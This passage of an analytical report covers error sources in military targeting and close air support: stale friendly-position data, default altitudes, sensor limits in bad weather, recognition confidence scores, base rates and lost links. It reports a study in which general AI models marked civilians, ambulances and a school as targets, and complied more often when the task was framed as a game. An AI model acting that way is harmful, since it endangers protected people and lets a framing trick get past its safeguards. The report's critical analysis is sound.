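All three were unfinished in 2020, since the approved changes were incomplete and the other five had not yet been approved. Labelled coordinates would address the kind of confusion seen in Afghanistan and Djibouti if the person or device labelled them correctly.

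The practical situation was better than "none fully implemented" suggests. The responsible committee had decided in 2017 that equipment with changes 1 and 2 could conduct digital close air support. Change 3, for sending still images, may no longer be needed because crews now use video, and a service can skip changes it does not need. But there had been little testing. Only changes 1 and 2 had been formally assessed at the main demonstration events, which did not include jammed communications. Officials also warned that equipment might stop meeting the standard after a later software update.

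The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendations, but aircraft updates can follow a seven-year cycle. No public source appears to give the status of the ten changes in 2025 or 2026, so the 2020 findings may be out of date. Incomplete messages matter more for autonomous aircraft than for crewed ones, because a pilot can ask for the missing data by radio. An autonomous aircraft needs either a person to handle the query or software that stops the attack when required data is missing.

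### Friendly positions that are too old to show

In October 2019, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East began using software called Situational Awareness Service – Enhanced, which sends friendly positions to aircraft. When a pilot asks which friendly units are near a target, the system sends the positions of the closest ones, usually up to five, to the cockpit display. It is also designed to send a text message with the number of friendly units nearby, even if that number is zero. After 45 seconds, it should remove the positions from the display.

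Soon after installation, the software failed to send any ground units' positions to aircraft. The Defense Information Systems Agency later traced the failure to one setting. The system ignores positions older than a chosen age, typically 600 seconds, but someone had set the limit to one second, which the software accepted as a valid value. Almost no unit reports its position that often, so the filter removed them all.

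An empty display can mean that no friendly troops are nearby or that the system has discarded their positions. If the same filter also applied to the text message, a pilot could have received a count of zero while friendly troops were beside the target. Showing how many records the filter had removed would distinguish the two cases.

Under the usual ten-minute limit, a position can pass the filter and still be dangerously wrong, because troops walking at 5 kilometres an hour cover more than 800 metres in that time. No single limit solves this, because one strict enough to remove outdated positions also hides troops whose positions have not been updated recently. The display therefore needs to show the age of each position beside it.

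The system also sometimes left old aircraft positions on the display and sent repeated text messages, but specialists could not reproduce either fault. Operators kept the system running by restarting the Link 16 channel to clear the old positions and switching off the text messages, which were one of the ways the system was meant to tell pilots about nearby troops. GAO attributed the setup errors partly to a lack of training for the staff who took over the system after it was installed.

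### Default heights and the Fort Drum accident

A fire-direction computer needs the target's height as well as its position on the map. *FM 6-40c1*, a set of changes to the US Army's gunnery manual, lists the gun and target being at the same altitude as one of the standard conditions for artillery calculations. When they aren't, the staff or the computer must correct for the difference.

The effect of a wrong height depends on the angle of fall, which is the angle between the shell's path and the horizontal as it lands. Suppose the computer has the correct height for the guns but takes the target to be 200 metres lower than it is. It will aim for a point 200 metres underground, and the shell will hit the surface before it reaches the target. If the last part of the path is roughly straight and the ground is fairly level, then:

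range error ≈ height error ÷ tan(angle of fall)

200 m ÷ tan 30° ≈ 346 m

The same height error would make a shell falling at 15 degrees land about 746 metres short, compared with only 115 metres at 60 degrees, so height errors matter much more for shells on a flat path.

A default altitude of zero would be wrong at almost any inland site. If the computer used zero for both the guns and the target, the two errors might largely cancel out. The danger arises when the computer uses the correct height for the guns but the default for the target. Someone who had tested the software only on a flat range near sea level might never see a problem.

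Some accounts attribute a fatal accident at Fort Drum, New York, on 20 March 2002 to a default altitude. During a live-fire exercise, two high-explosive howitzer shells landed about a mile and a half short of their target, near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* gives the final toll as two dead and 13 wounded. The Associated Press (2002) reported that the 105 mm shells were fired from about three miles away and that the soldiers were roughly 200 yards outside the target area.

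According to the Associated Press' *Army Training Accident Kills Soldier*, the Army sent investigators from Fort Rucker, Alabama, and expected a report within six to nine months. No public investigation report or detailed press account appears to support the claim that software supplied a default altitude.

The 346-metre example illustrates how a height error works and does not reconstruct what happened at Fort Drum. For a round to fall a mile and a half (about 2,400 metres) short, the height error would have to be nearly 1,400 metres at an angle of fall of 30 degrees, or more than 400 metres at 10 degrees. The public facts do not include the guns' settings or the heights involved, so nobody can tell from them whether a wrong height played any part.

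Too little propellant could also have made the Fort Drum shells fall short, since crews can load the wrong amount even when the computer's figures are right. At Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in 1989, a round killed three soldiers outside the target area. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldiers Charged in Artillery Lapse That Killed Three* reports that the Army charged two members of the gun crew with negligent homicide for using too much powder. Both Fort Drum shells fell short, which suggests a shared cause, but that cause could have been either a wrong calculation or the wrong amount of propellant.

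The obvious protection against a default height is to leave the field empty and stop the calculation until someone fills it in. Many systems can instead look up the height from a stored terrain map. This saves work and avoids typing mistakes, but it removes a check. When a person finds the height separately, a mismatch with the map may reveal that the coordinates are wrong, whereas a height looked up from wrong coordinates will always match the map at those coordinates.

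Comparing the target with friendly positions also has limits. Until its developers added friendly-force tracking, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) included a friendly unit only if its information or equipment contributed directly to fire support, according to AFCEA. Even a complete list of friendly units protects only against choosing the wrong aim point. If a mistake makes the shells land far from a safe aim point, the software will already have approved the mission.

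### What tests of the newer software have measured

The US Army is replacing AFATDS with a version called the Artillery Execution Suite. *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) describes a July 2024 usability test, also at Fort Drum, by soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division Artillery. The soldiers had never seen the software and received no formal guidance. Their tasks included adding units, creating a target and installing extra features.

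They could generally find their way around the new system, and some said it was ten times faster than the old one. They suggested more than 40 improvements, including a search function, alphabetical drop-down lists and colours that made targets easier to see on the map. The Army wants to cut training from 120 hours to 40 or less.

Kress and Castillo both worked for the office developing the software, and their article gives no error rates. Clearer lists and colours could well prevent mistakes, since it is easy to choose the wrong entry from a long list under pressure. But a soldier can create a target quickly and still give it the wrong height. To find out whether the new system is safer, testers would need to give soldiers wrong but plausible values on both the old and new systems and count how many soldiers noticed them.

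The older software still received updates in the meantime. Artillery troops were testing two of its software packages in 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Ft. Sill Artillery Soldiers test updates to advanced high-tech targeting systems* (2021). As of 2026, there appear to be no public results on the new suite's accuracy or safety.

### Acknowledgement and readback

Receiving equipment can automatically acknowledge a digital message. This proves that the message arrived, but not that anyone has read it or that the figures ended up in the right fields. A spoken readback provides more evidence, because a person has to take in the figures and may notice something odd while repeating them, but it still mainly tests whether the figures were copied correctly.

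| Reply | What it shows | Would it expose the observer's own position sent as the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic acknowledgement | The message arrived | No |
| Readback of the message | The receiver has the same figures as the sender | Only if someone recognises the figures |
| Readback from the weapon or aircraft system | The weapon or aircraft holds those figures | Only if someone recognises the figures |
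| Description of the place at those coordinates | Where the receiver thinks the target is | Probably |

Reading the figures back from the weapon also catches bad conversions between formats. A description of the place the coordinates mark is more useful for catching an error like the one in December 2001. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Taliban were on ridges across a river from the Americans. If the B-52's crew had replied that the coordinates marked a hilltop on the Americans' own side, the controller would have had good reason to stop the attack.

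An autonomous aircraft could send an equivalent reply by identifying what is at the coordinates and calculating their distance from the controller. The distance is an independent check only if the controller's position comes from a source other than the target message. If the aircraft calculated that position from line 8, it would repeat the error and report a distance that wrongly appeared safe.

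The Department of Defense's claim that digital messages reduce human error is credible for mishearing and mistyping. But when nobody has to read the figures aloud or retype them, fewer people look at them before the weapon receives them. A controller can recover some of that scrutiny by asking for a description of the target while the aircraft is still holding, when a few seconds' delay matters little.

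## Target recognition in poor weather, smoke and clutter

Describing what stands at the target's coordinates can expose an error in them only if a person or sensor can see the place clearly. Poor visibility makes both people and software more likely to misidentify a target. When cloud hides the target from the aircrew, the JTAC may also have to switch from bomb on target to bomb on coordinate, and the crew then lose their chance to notice that the coordinates mark the wrong thing.

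### How weather affects each sensor

A visible-light camera records reflected light. A thermal infrared sensor records the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths roughly 5 to 20 times longer than those of visible light. A laser designator puts a spot of coded light on the target for a weapon to home in on. Most designators use near-infrared light, so weather affects them much as it affects a camera. Radar emits its own radio waves, which are usually a few centimetres long for imaging the ground.

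Particles much smaller than the wavelength of light barely affect it. Many smoke particles are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, well below thermal wavelengths, so a thermal sensor can often detect targets through smoke that blocks a visible-light camera. Fog droplets are usually larger than thermal wavelengths, so the same sensor has much less advantage in thick fog.

| Condition | Visible camera | Thermal infrared | Laser designation | Radar |
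|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and fog | Lose the target | Often lose it too | Block or scatter the beam | Little effect |
| Rain | Lowers contrast | Lowers contrast and evens out surface temperatures | Weakens the spot | Heavy rain weakens the signal and adds false echoes |
| Snow | Hides outlines and markings | Covers warm surfaces | Falling snow scatters the beam | Wet snow changes the echoes |
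| Dust | Hides the target | Thick dust also hides it | Scatters the beam | Usually little effect |
| Smoke | Hides the target | Often little effect, unless the smoke is designed to block infrared | Weakens or scatters the beam | Little effect |
| Heat | Shimmer blurs detail | Hot ground can match a vehicle's temperature | Shimmer spreads the spot | Little effect |

Radar has an advantage in cloud and smoke, but its images lack colour and painted markings because they show how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves. Fences, rocks and metal roofs can all produce bright echoes.

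Light passing through haze weakens exponentially:

I = I₀ × e^(−βL)

Here I₀ is the initial light intensity, I is the intensity that arrives directly, L is the distance, and β measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light of a given wavelength. When β is 1 per kilometre (a visibility of about 4 kilometres), 37 percent of the light gets through 1 kilometre of air, 14 percent through 2 kilometres and 1.8 percent through 4 kilometres.

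A JTAC 500 metres from the target would receive 61 percent of its light through this haze. An aircrew 6 kilometres away would receive about 0.25 percent if the haze were equally thick all the way up. The JTAC could reasonably call the target easy to see while the crew's screen showed only a grey blur.

Laser light has to travel from the designator to the target and then from the target to the weapon. If each leg is 2 kilometres long, only 1.8 percent of the light gets through both, not counting what the target absorbs or reflects elsewhere. Cloud or smoke near the designator also scatters some light back, and a weapon may detect that light instead of the spot on the target.

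### Why fewer usable pixels matter

Haze adds scattered light to the image, which reduces the contrast between dark and bright areas. A pixel on the target is useful only if it differs from the background by more than the sensor's random noise. Detection means noticing that something is there, recognition means telling a tank from a truck, and identification means naming the model.

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, used tests with human observers to work out rules of thumb for how much detail people need to make out a target. Converted to pixels, his rules give an observer about an even chance of detecting an object that is 2 pixels across its smallest dimension, recognising it at 8 and identifying it at 13. The figures assume reasonable contrast and may not apply exactly to software.

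If each pixel covers 20 centimetres, a vehicle 2.4 metres high spans 12 pixels, which is enough to recognise it and nearly enough to identify it. If haze and blur leave only details larger than 60 centimetres, the vehicle spans the equivalent of 4 pixels, which is enough to detect an object but not to tell reliably what it is. Worse haze would hide the vehicle altogether, but the partly degraded image may be more dangerous to nearby troops because the detected object can still be treated as a target.

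### From image to class and confidence score

Most recognition software in use today relies on a neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on labelled examples. A typical system works as follows:

1. It resizes the image or cuts it into tiles, which can discard fine detail.
2. The network responds to edges and textures, then to larger shapes made from them.
3. It draws boxes around possible objects and calculates a raw score for each class, such as "tank" or "truck".
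4. It converts the raw scores into confidence scores.
5. It discards boxes below a chosen threshold and merges boxes that cover the same object.
6. It displays the remaining boxes or passes them to tracking software.

In the Maven Smart System, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

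A common method for step 4, called softmax, divides 100 percent among the available classes:

confidence in class k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

If the raw scores are 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor", the method gives "tank" 94 percent, "truck" 5 percent and "tractor" 2 percent, rounded. If the object is a piece of farm machinery that belongs to none of the classes, the percentages must still add up to 100, so "tank" can come out at 94 percent merely because the other classes fit worse. Many systems add a "background" class or score each class separately, which helps, but neither guarantees a low score for an unfamiliar object.

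A correct classification may also be too general to act on. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. In Ukraine both armies use the T-72, so even after identifying one, someone still has to establish whose it is.

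Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the software is right. For example, about 90 percent of the labels it assigns with 90 percent confidence should be correct. Developers can calibrate the scores using test images, but the calibration may stop working when the sensor, the weather or the mix of objects changes.

### Training data that differ from the field

The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental US Air Force program that was poorly calibrated. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but put its accuracy at 90 percent.

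Weather was not a factor in Simpson's account. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the result how much each contributed. Simpson gave no sample size, and "90 percent" could be an average confidence score or the share of answers given with high confidence. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

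Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator quoted in the article, calls such software "brittle", meaning that it works within narrow conditions and fails outside them. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is much harder. Military developers therefore often add synthetic images, which can supply missing views but may leave out the mud, damage and clutter of a real battlefield.

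Pierson adds that classification rules can keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model, and approval processes can prevent updates while an enemy changes its equipment and camouflage. Training sets also need what she calls negative examples, images of things that are not targets. Without enough of them, software may learn to find tanks but not to reject combine harvesters.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. It claims that targeting software trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators cannot be relied on to notice. Simpson's example shows that this can happen, but not that it always will, since developers can train the software on varied conditions and test whether its performance differs between them.

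Machines misclassified targets before they were trained on images. In 2003 a US Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both men on board. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing.

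### Decoys and tracks that change objects

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, held by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and Marines in late 2020, teams used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The result showed that the algorithm could pick out a tank-like shape on uncluttered ground, which is a fairly easy test. An inflatable tank is a sensible practice target, but in war it would be a decoy, and the same detection would be a false alarm.

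Camouflage causes automatic targeting to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are "all still camouflaged". His figure is a manufacturer's estimate from the front, with no published test behind it. He thought automatic targeting worked better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

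Tracking software can lose an object after finding the right one. The tracker predicts where the object will be in the next frame and attaches the object's label to the detection that fits best. Suppose an enemy truck moving at 10 metres per second disappears behind smoke for 3 seconds. It could have travelled 30 metres, or stopped. If a friendly truck comes out of the smoke near the predicted position, the tracker may label it as the enemy truck.

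Suppose the JTAC approved an attack on "vehicle 4" before the smoke arrived. The number and class on the screen still look right, but they now belong to a friendly vehicle. The approval was correct for the object the JTAC saw, and the tracker followed its matching rule correctly, but "vehicle 4" now refers to one truck for the JTAC and another for the aircraft. This is the same kind of coupling failure as the two positions for "the platoon". A pilot following by eye can also pick up the wrong truck after a gap, but is more likely to mention having lost sight of it. Software can offer similar protection by reporting every gap in tracking and treating the earlier approval as expired until someone confirms the target again.

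### What the Maven figures compare

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" now covers a wider programme that includes target recognition software, while the Maven Smart System is the platform where commanders and staff view data from many sources. An accuracy figure for the recognition software therefore does not measure the accuracy of the whole platform.

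Special operators in Somalia found early versions of the software useless and disconnected them, though the models later sometimes helped the operators detect people and vehicles, according to Lawfare's account of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project.

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of target recognition by Maven and by people in 2024. Air Force Times summarises it as about 60 percent accuracy for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg's own account was narrower. It compared Maven with soldiers at identifying a tank, and the bad weather was snow.

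These numbers suggest that the soldiers were better at that task at the time. They leave out most of what a tester would want to know, including the number of images, the distance, the sensor and the rate of false alarms. No public figure appears to exist for the soldiers in snow. Comparing their 84 percent overall with Maven's 30 percent in snow would overstate their advantage, because snow makes tanks harder for people to identify too.

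Newer systems have probably improved on those from 2021 and 2024, but public sources don't show by how much. Late in 2026 the US Army said it had tested its aided target recognition software with an operational unit and adapted it for drones. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army trains the models on images from varied environments to find hidden targets in degraded conditions. Such training is a reasonable response to brittleness, but the Army gave no accuracy figures. It plans a live flight test at Yuma, in the Arizona desert, which should reveal more about performance in heat and dust than in snow.

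The Army is also moving target recognition from drones to ground vehicles, which Breaking Defense describes as a change from an overhead view to a "horizontal view". The Air Force's program failed partly because the viewing angle changed, so results from drones may not apply to ground vehicles.

Soldiers may soon be able to correct such mismatches themselves. According to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, the Army wants soldiers and developers to be able to adjust models in the field, where computing power is scarce. A unit could add local images of snow-covered vehicles within days. But the adjusted model would be less thoroughly tested than the original, and improving it for snow may make it worse at something else.

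Other developers are trying to improve the image before anyone interprets it. Shephard's *US military tests AI algorithm to support missions in low-light scenarios* (2026) describes US trials of Deepnight software that enhances night vision, but again gives no performance figures. Such software can make faint detail easier to see, but testers would also need to check that it doesn't add convincing detail that the sensor never recorded.

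### Why most alerts can be false

An accuracy figure is of little use for judging how far to trust an alert without the base rate, which is the share of objects in the scene that are hostile. In a hypothetical scene of 1,000 objects, 2 percent are hostile. In clear weather, the software detects 90 percent of the hostile objects and falsely flags 5 percent of the others. In poor weather, it detects 60 percent and falsely flags 15 percent.

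| | Clear weather | Poor weather |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 20 | 20 |
| Hostile objects detected | 18 | 12 |
| Other objects | 980 | 980 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 |
| Total alerts | 67 | 159 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 27% | 7.5% |

The general formula is:

share of correct alerts = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of objects that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

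In this example, poor weather more than doubles the number of alerts, even though the software finds fewer enemies. The other 980 objects might be tractors, wrecks, ambulances and the supported unit's own vehicles.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of objects that are hostile. If half the objects were hostile, as they might be when an armoured column attacks across open ground, 95 percent of alerts would be correct in clear weather and 80 percent in poor weather. A developer who tests software on images that mostly contain enemy vehicles will therefore report a much higher share of correct alerts than a JTAC would see in a town, where few objects are hostile. The same arithmetic applies to people, whose false alarms also make up a larger share of their reports when real targets are rare.

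### A second look at the same image

Having a person review each alert can help, but how much depends on what the person can see. In the clear-weather example, suppose a reviewer works from an independent source and accepts 90 percent of the real targets and 5 percent of the false alarms. That leaves about 16 real targets and 2 or 3 false alarms, so 87 percent of the accepted alerts are correct.

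If the reviewer has only the software's image, a tractor that haze has blurred into the shape of a tank will look like a tank to the reviewer too, and the box and label draw attention to the resemblance. If the reviewer accepts half the false alarms, only 40 percent of the accepted alerts are correct. If the reviewer accepts every alert, the figure stays at 27 percent. This can happen without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, because the image lacks the evidence needed to reject the alert. Similarly, the B-1B crew could not have found the soldiers' strobes by studying the pod's video more carefully.

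Human reviewers are more useful when they have information that the image lacks. In a 2025 US Air Force test of planning software, which proposes attacks rather than recognising targets, some of the plans called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A person who had read the weather forecast could reject such a plan. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that the errors were subtle, which made correcting them take more expertise.

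Cropsey, an Air Force official, is more optimistic about human checks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that if a service restricts AI to narrow uses, operators will have a good idea of what results to expect and can question odd ones. This seems right for a familiar task, such as counting vehicles at a crossing that the unit has watched for a week. It is less reassuring during a first attack in an unfamiliar valley, when nobody has much basis for expecting a particular result.

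Pierson also notes that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty. A JTAC who sees "tank, 90 percent" may have no agreed way to turn that score into a decision, or to find out whether it came from tests in similar weather. Displaying the test conditions beside the score would at least show the JTAC when they differ from current conditions.

### Where machines and combined sensors do better

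Software can search large areas for long periods better than people can, because it doesn't tire and can compare every part of a new satellite image with an earlier one. Pierson says that models already outperform people at some detection and classification tasks, and that analysts still treat the results as merely advisory. Her experience gives the claim some weight, but she cites no figures. Finding changes around a distant base is also a different task from recognising one vehicle near friendly troops.

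The evidence on efficiency is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That saving doesn't show whether the smaller team chose the wrong target less often.

Combining sensors addresses bad weather more directly. Radar can find a metal object beneath cloud, and a thermal sensor can later show whether its engine is warm. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor improves the result as the independent reviewer did in the clear-weather example, from 27 to 87 percent. A person with only a camera would probably do worse in cloud than software with radar, however good the person's judgement.

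Combined sensors can still fail together, since heavy rain affects cameras, infrared sensors and some radars at once. Software must also match observations from different sensors to the correct object. If a friendly vehicle and an enemy one are 40 metres apart, a 40-metre error in aligning the radar and infrared images could pair one vehicle's radar echo with the other's heat signature. The display would then show a single target that two sensors had apparently confirmed.

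The Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources during the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. More sources should help people cross-check a target if they have time, but Manson thinks the growing speed of the process is eroding their ability to do so (GZERO Media, 2026).

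### General models and the Vals AI study

Fielded recognition software usually does one job, such as finding vehicles in overhead video. General models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini can answer questions about almost any image, but their makers did not build them as military sensors. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that the Department of Defense has used machine vision in targeting since 2021. It says the department began using language models later and has adopted them faster than anyone can test them for battlefield conditions.

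In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published a study of such models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, used three settings:

- In the drone setting, models marked targets in images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine that included soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances.
- In the survey setting, models reported whether people were visible, and then saw images of the aftermath of simulated strikes on the places they had reported.
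- In the satellite setting, models marked and ranked targets in real images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex.

Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. In the satellite setting, researchers showed each model an area containing a school 32 times. Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times and OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. When the researchers told the models that it was a game, Claude's count rose only to 23, but three OpenAI models selected the school 9, 11 and 13 times.

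That jump makes it hard to use the results to rank how well the models recognise what is in an image. The images showed the same school in both versions, so the zeros may have come partly from caution about a military request, and not only from recognising a school. The drone results have the same problem. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, says that GPT-6 Astra's compliance in that setting rose from 6 to 92 percent when the researchers presented the task as a game. A model that refuses to mark anything avoids marking civilians but also fails to find tanks.

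Vals AI says its tests did not measure how accurately the models choose targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how they would perform in real US military operations. The researchers had no access to the government versions of these models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that the uses in the study broke its rules and that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The study is good evidence that public models can pick protected people and buildings when asked for targets, but it gives no error rate for Maven or for a drone's onboard software.

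It also does not explain the real attack on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which was a deep strike and not close air support. Air Force Times reports that UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, and that former military officials blamed outdated data maintained by people. The US military had not published an explanation when the article appeared.

General models could still affect recognition software indirectly. Albeu reports that they are too slow to guide an attack drone live, but that Jaff and Ozerov consider them suitable for labelling large amounts of video, which developers could then use to train smaller programs that run on the drone. If the general model labelled ambulances as military vehicles, the smaller program could learn the same mistake. Checking the program's results with the same general model would then miss the mistake because both would mislabel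 the ambulances, which is a common-cause failure.

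## Lost links, delay and interference

A correct label on a vehicle protects nearby troops only if it reaches the controller in time. People and machines in close support exchange speech, video, commands and positions over several radio links, and one link can fail while the others keep working. The controller and the aircraft then have different information, often with no sign that anything is wrong.

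### What each loss hides

| What fails | What the controller loses | What the aircraft loses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | The crew's questions and readbacks | Spoken clearances, corrections and abort calls | Silence can pass for agreement |
| Video | The aircraft's view of the target | Nothing, though a remote crew may lose the view too | A frozen picture looks like a quiet scene |
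| Control link | The means to redirect or stop an uncrewed aircraft | New orders | Video may still arrive, so the aircraft seems to be under control |
| Friendly-force tracking | Positions of units out of sight | Updates to those positions | Old symbols can stay on the map |
| Satellite navigation | Reliable positions from the aircraft | Its own position | Wrong coordinates look as precise as right ones |

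If a drone loses its control link but still sends video, the controller can see a friendly truck pull up beside the target but cannot stop the attack. If only the video is lost, the controller can still stop the attack but won't see the truck, and so has no reason to intervene.

A remote crew see the battlefield only through the link, so one video failure can blind both them and the JTAC, whereas the pilot of a crewed aircraft can still look out of the window. The gunship at Kunduz lost its data link but kept its voice radio, so its crew were better connected than a remote crew would be after losing all their links at once.

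Wrong information is harder to notice than missing information. A frozen frame of an empty field looks like live video of it unless the picture includes a running clock. Baker reports in *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* that operators sometimes receive video from another drone, even an enemy's, because so many drones share so few frequencies.

### Terrain, relays, congestion and interference

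Most tactical radios need a fairly clear path between antennas. Suppose a JTAC is in a valley, and a ridge 1 kilometre away rises 300 metres above them. The lowest clear line over the ridge climbs 300 metres per kilometre, so an aircraft 10 kilometres away on the far side must be more than 3,000 metres above the JTAC. If it circles at 2,500 metres above the JTAC, it will lose contact on the distant part of each orbit and regain it on the near part.

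Satellite radio works past most ridges, and GAO describes it as the main way for JTACs to talk beyond line of sight. But relaying a message adds delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres high, and back down, and encoding, encrypting and forwarding it add more. A person who has to listen to a message and repeat it usually adds far more delay than the satellite does.

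Congestion delays messages before it blocks them. In a simple model in which messages arrive at random and wait their turn:

average delay = sending time ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

If a message takes half a second to send, the average delay is 1 second on a half-full network, 5 seconds at 90 percent of capacity and 10 seconds at 95 percent. The network still delivers every message, but a digital abort call could arrive after the bomb unless it has priority over routine traffic. Baker's source, the Ukrainian drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko, said that more than 60 drones might be in the air over a single mile of front.

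Interference adds unwanted radio energy, which makes the real signal harder to pick out. The sender may have to retransmit lost parts of a message, so mild interference can also look like delay.

US officials told GAO that limits on the range and location had prevented them from including jammed communications in their demonstrations of digital close air support, and that they had no virtual test to use instead. They planned to disrupt satellite positioning at a 2020 event, though.

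### How far troops move while a position ages

The possible error in an old position is simply speed multiplied by age. For troops walking at 1.4 metres per second whose last reported position is 120 seconds old:

1.4 m/s × 120 s = 168 m

Troops walking in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second can move 168 metres in the two minutes after a position report. The controller doesn't know which direction they went, so they could be anywhere within 168 metres of the position on the display. If the display shows them 400 metres from the target, they could be only 232 metres from it. In the same two minutes, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could travel 1,200 metres from its displayed position.

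Positions keep ageing after they reach the cockpit. The Situational Awareness Service – Enhanced (SAS-E), the US system in which a one-second filter hid every ground unit, normally accepts positions up to 600 seconds old and displays them for another 45 seconds. Troops who walked for all 645 seconds could end up 903 metres from their symbol.

GAO found that nobody had reviewed how well SAS-E performed in use, and that nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. Officials from the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Joint Staff and the Air Force command each said their organisation was not the sponsor responsible for such a review, and none could say who was.

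The specialists' help did not come until July 2020, nine months after installation. Other regional commands were due to receive the software by the end of September. GAO does not link the fault to any friendly-fire incident, but pilots may have gone months without the ground positions the system was built to supply.

### Thirty seconds to stop an attack

Delay matters most when someone has to stop an attack that is already under way. Suppose a danger appears 30 seconds before the last moment an abort can work. The times below are illustrative, since no public source appears to give measured times for close support.

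| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the person watching | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| That person recognises the danger | 6 s | 7.5 s |
| The warning passes by voice to the weapon's operator | 8 s | 15.5 s |
| The abort command reaches the weapon | 1.5 s | 17 s |
| The weapon responds | 5 s | 22 s |

This leaves a margin of 8 seconds. A 10-second outage removes it, and the weapon responds 2 seconds too late.

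The effect of the outage depends on when it happens. If only the command link fails for the first 10 seconds, it does no harm because nobody needs that link until 15.5 seconds. If the same 10-second outage starts at 15.5 seconds, the command has to wait until 25.5 seconds and the weapon finishes responding at 32 seconds. An average figure for link reliability would not distinguish these cases.

Slow human responses can use up the margin even without an outage. If recognition and the voice relay each took 12 seconds, the total would also be 32 seconds. Halving both link delays with faster radios would save only 1.5 seconds. Letting the person who sees the danger send the abort directly would remove the 8-second relay and double the margin to 16 seconds. It would probably also lead to more mistaken aborts, which can endanger troops under fire.

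### The Predator strike near Sangin

On 6 April 2011, a missile from a US Predator drone killed two US servicemen near Sangin, in Afghanistan's Helmand Province. The Predator was remotely piloted, not autonomous, and a crew in Nevada chose when to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs the attack from interviews and a 381-page military investigation, and none of the errors it reports came from a broken link.

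The dead men, Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and the Navy medic Benjamin Rast, belonged to a Marine platoon that was searching a road for bombs. The platoon reported gunfire at 8.20 am. Marines at a base 12 miles away requested air support and had to decide whether to attack. The platoon's leader, Lieutenant Christopher Huff, told them that his men were on the road or within 50 yards of it. But walls and other barriers had pushed one group farther west, and some of its members were more than 200 yards from the road.

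At 8.41 the pilot saw flashes of gunfire beside three figures lying in a field. Within 31 seconds, the Marines at the base ordered the crew to prepare to strike if someone could confirm that the figures were hostile. They authorised the attack at 8.49.

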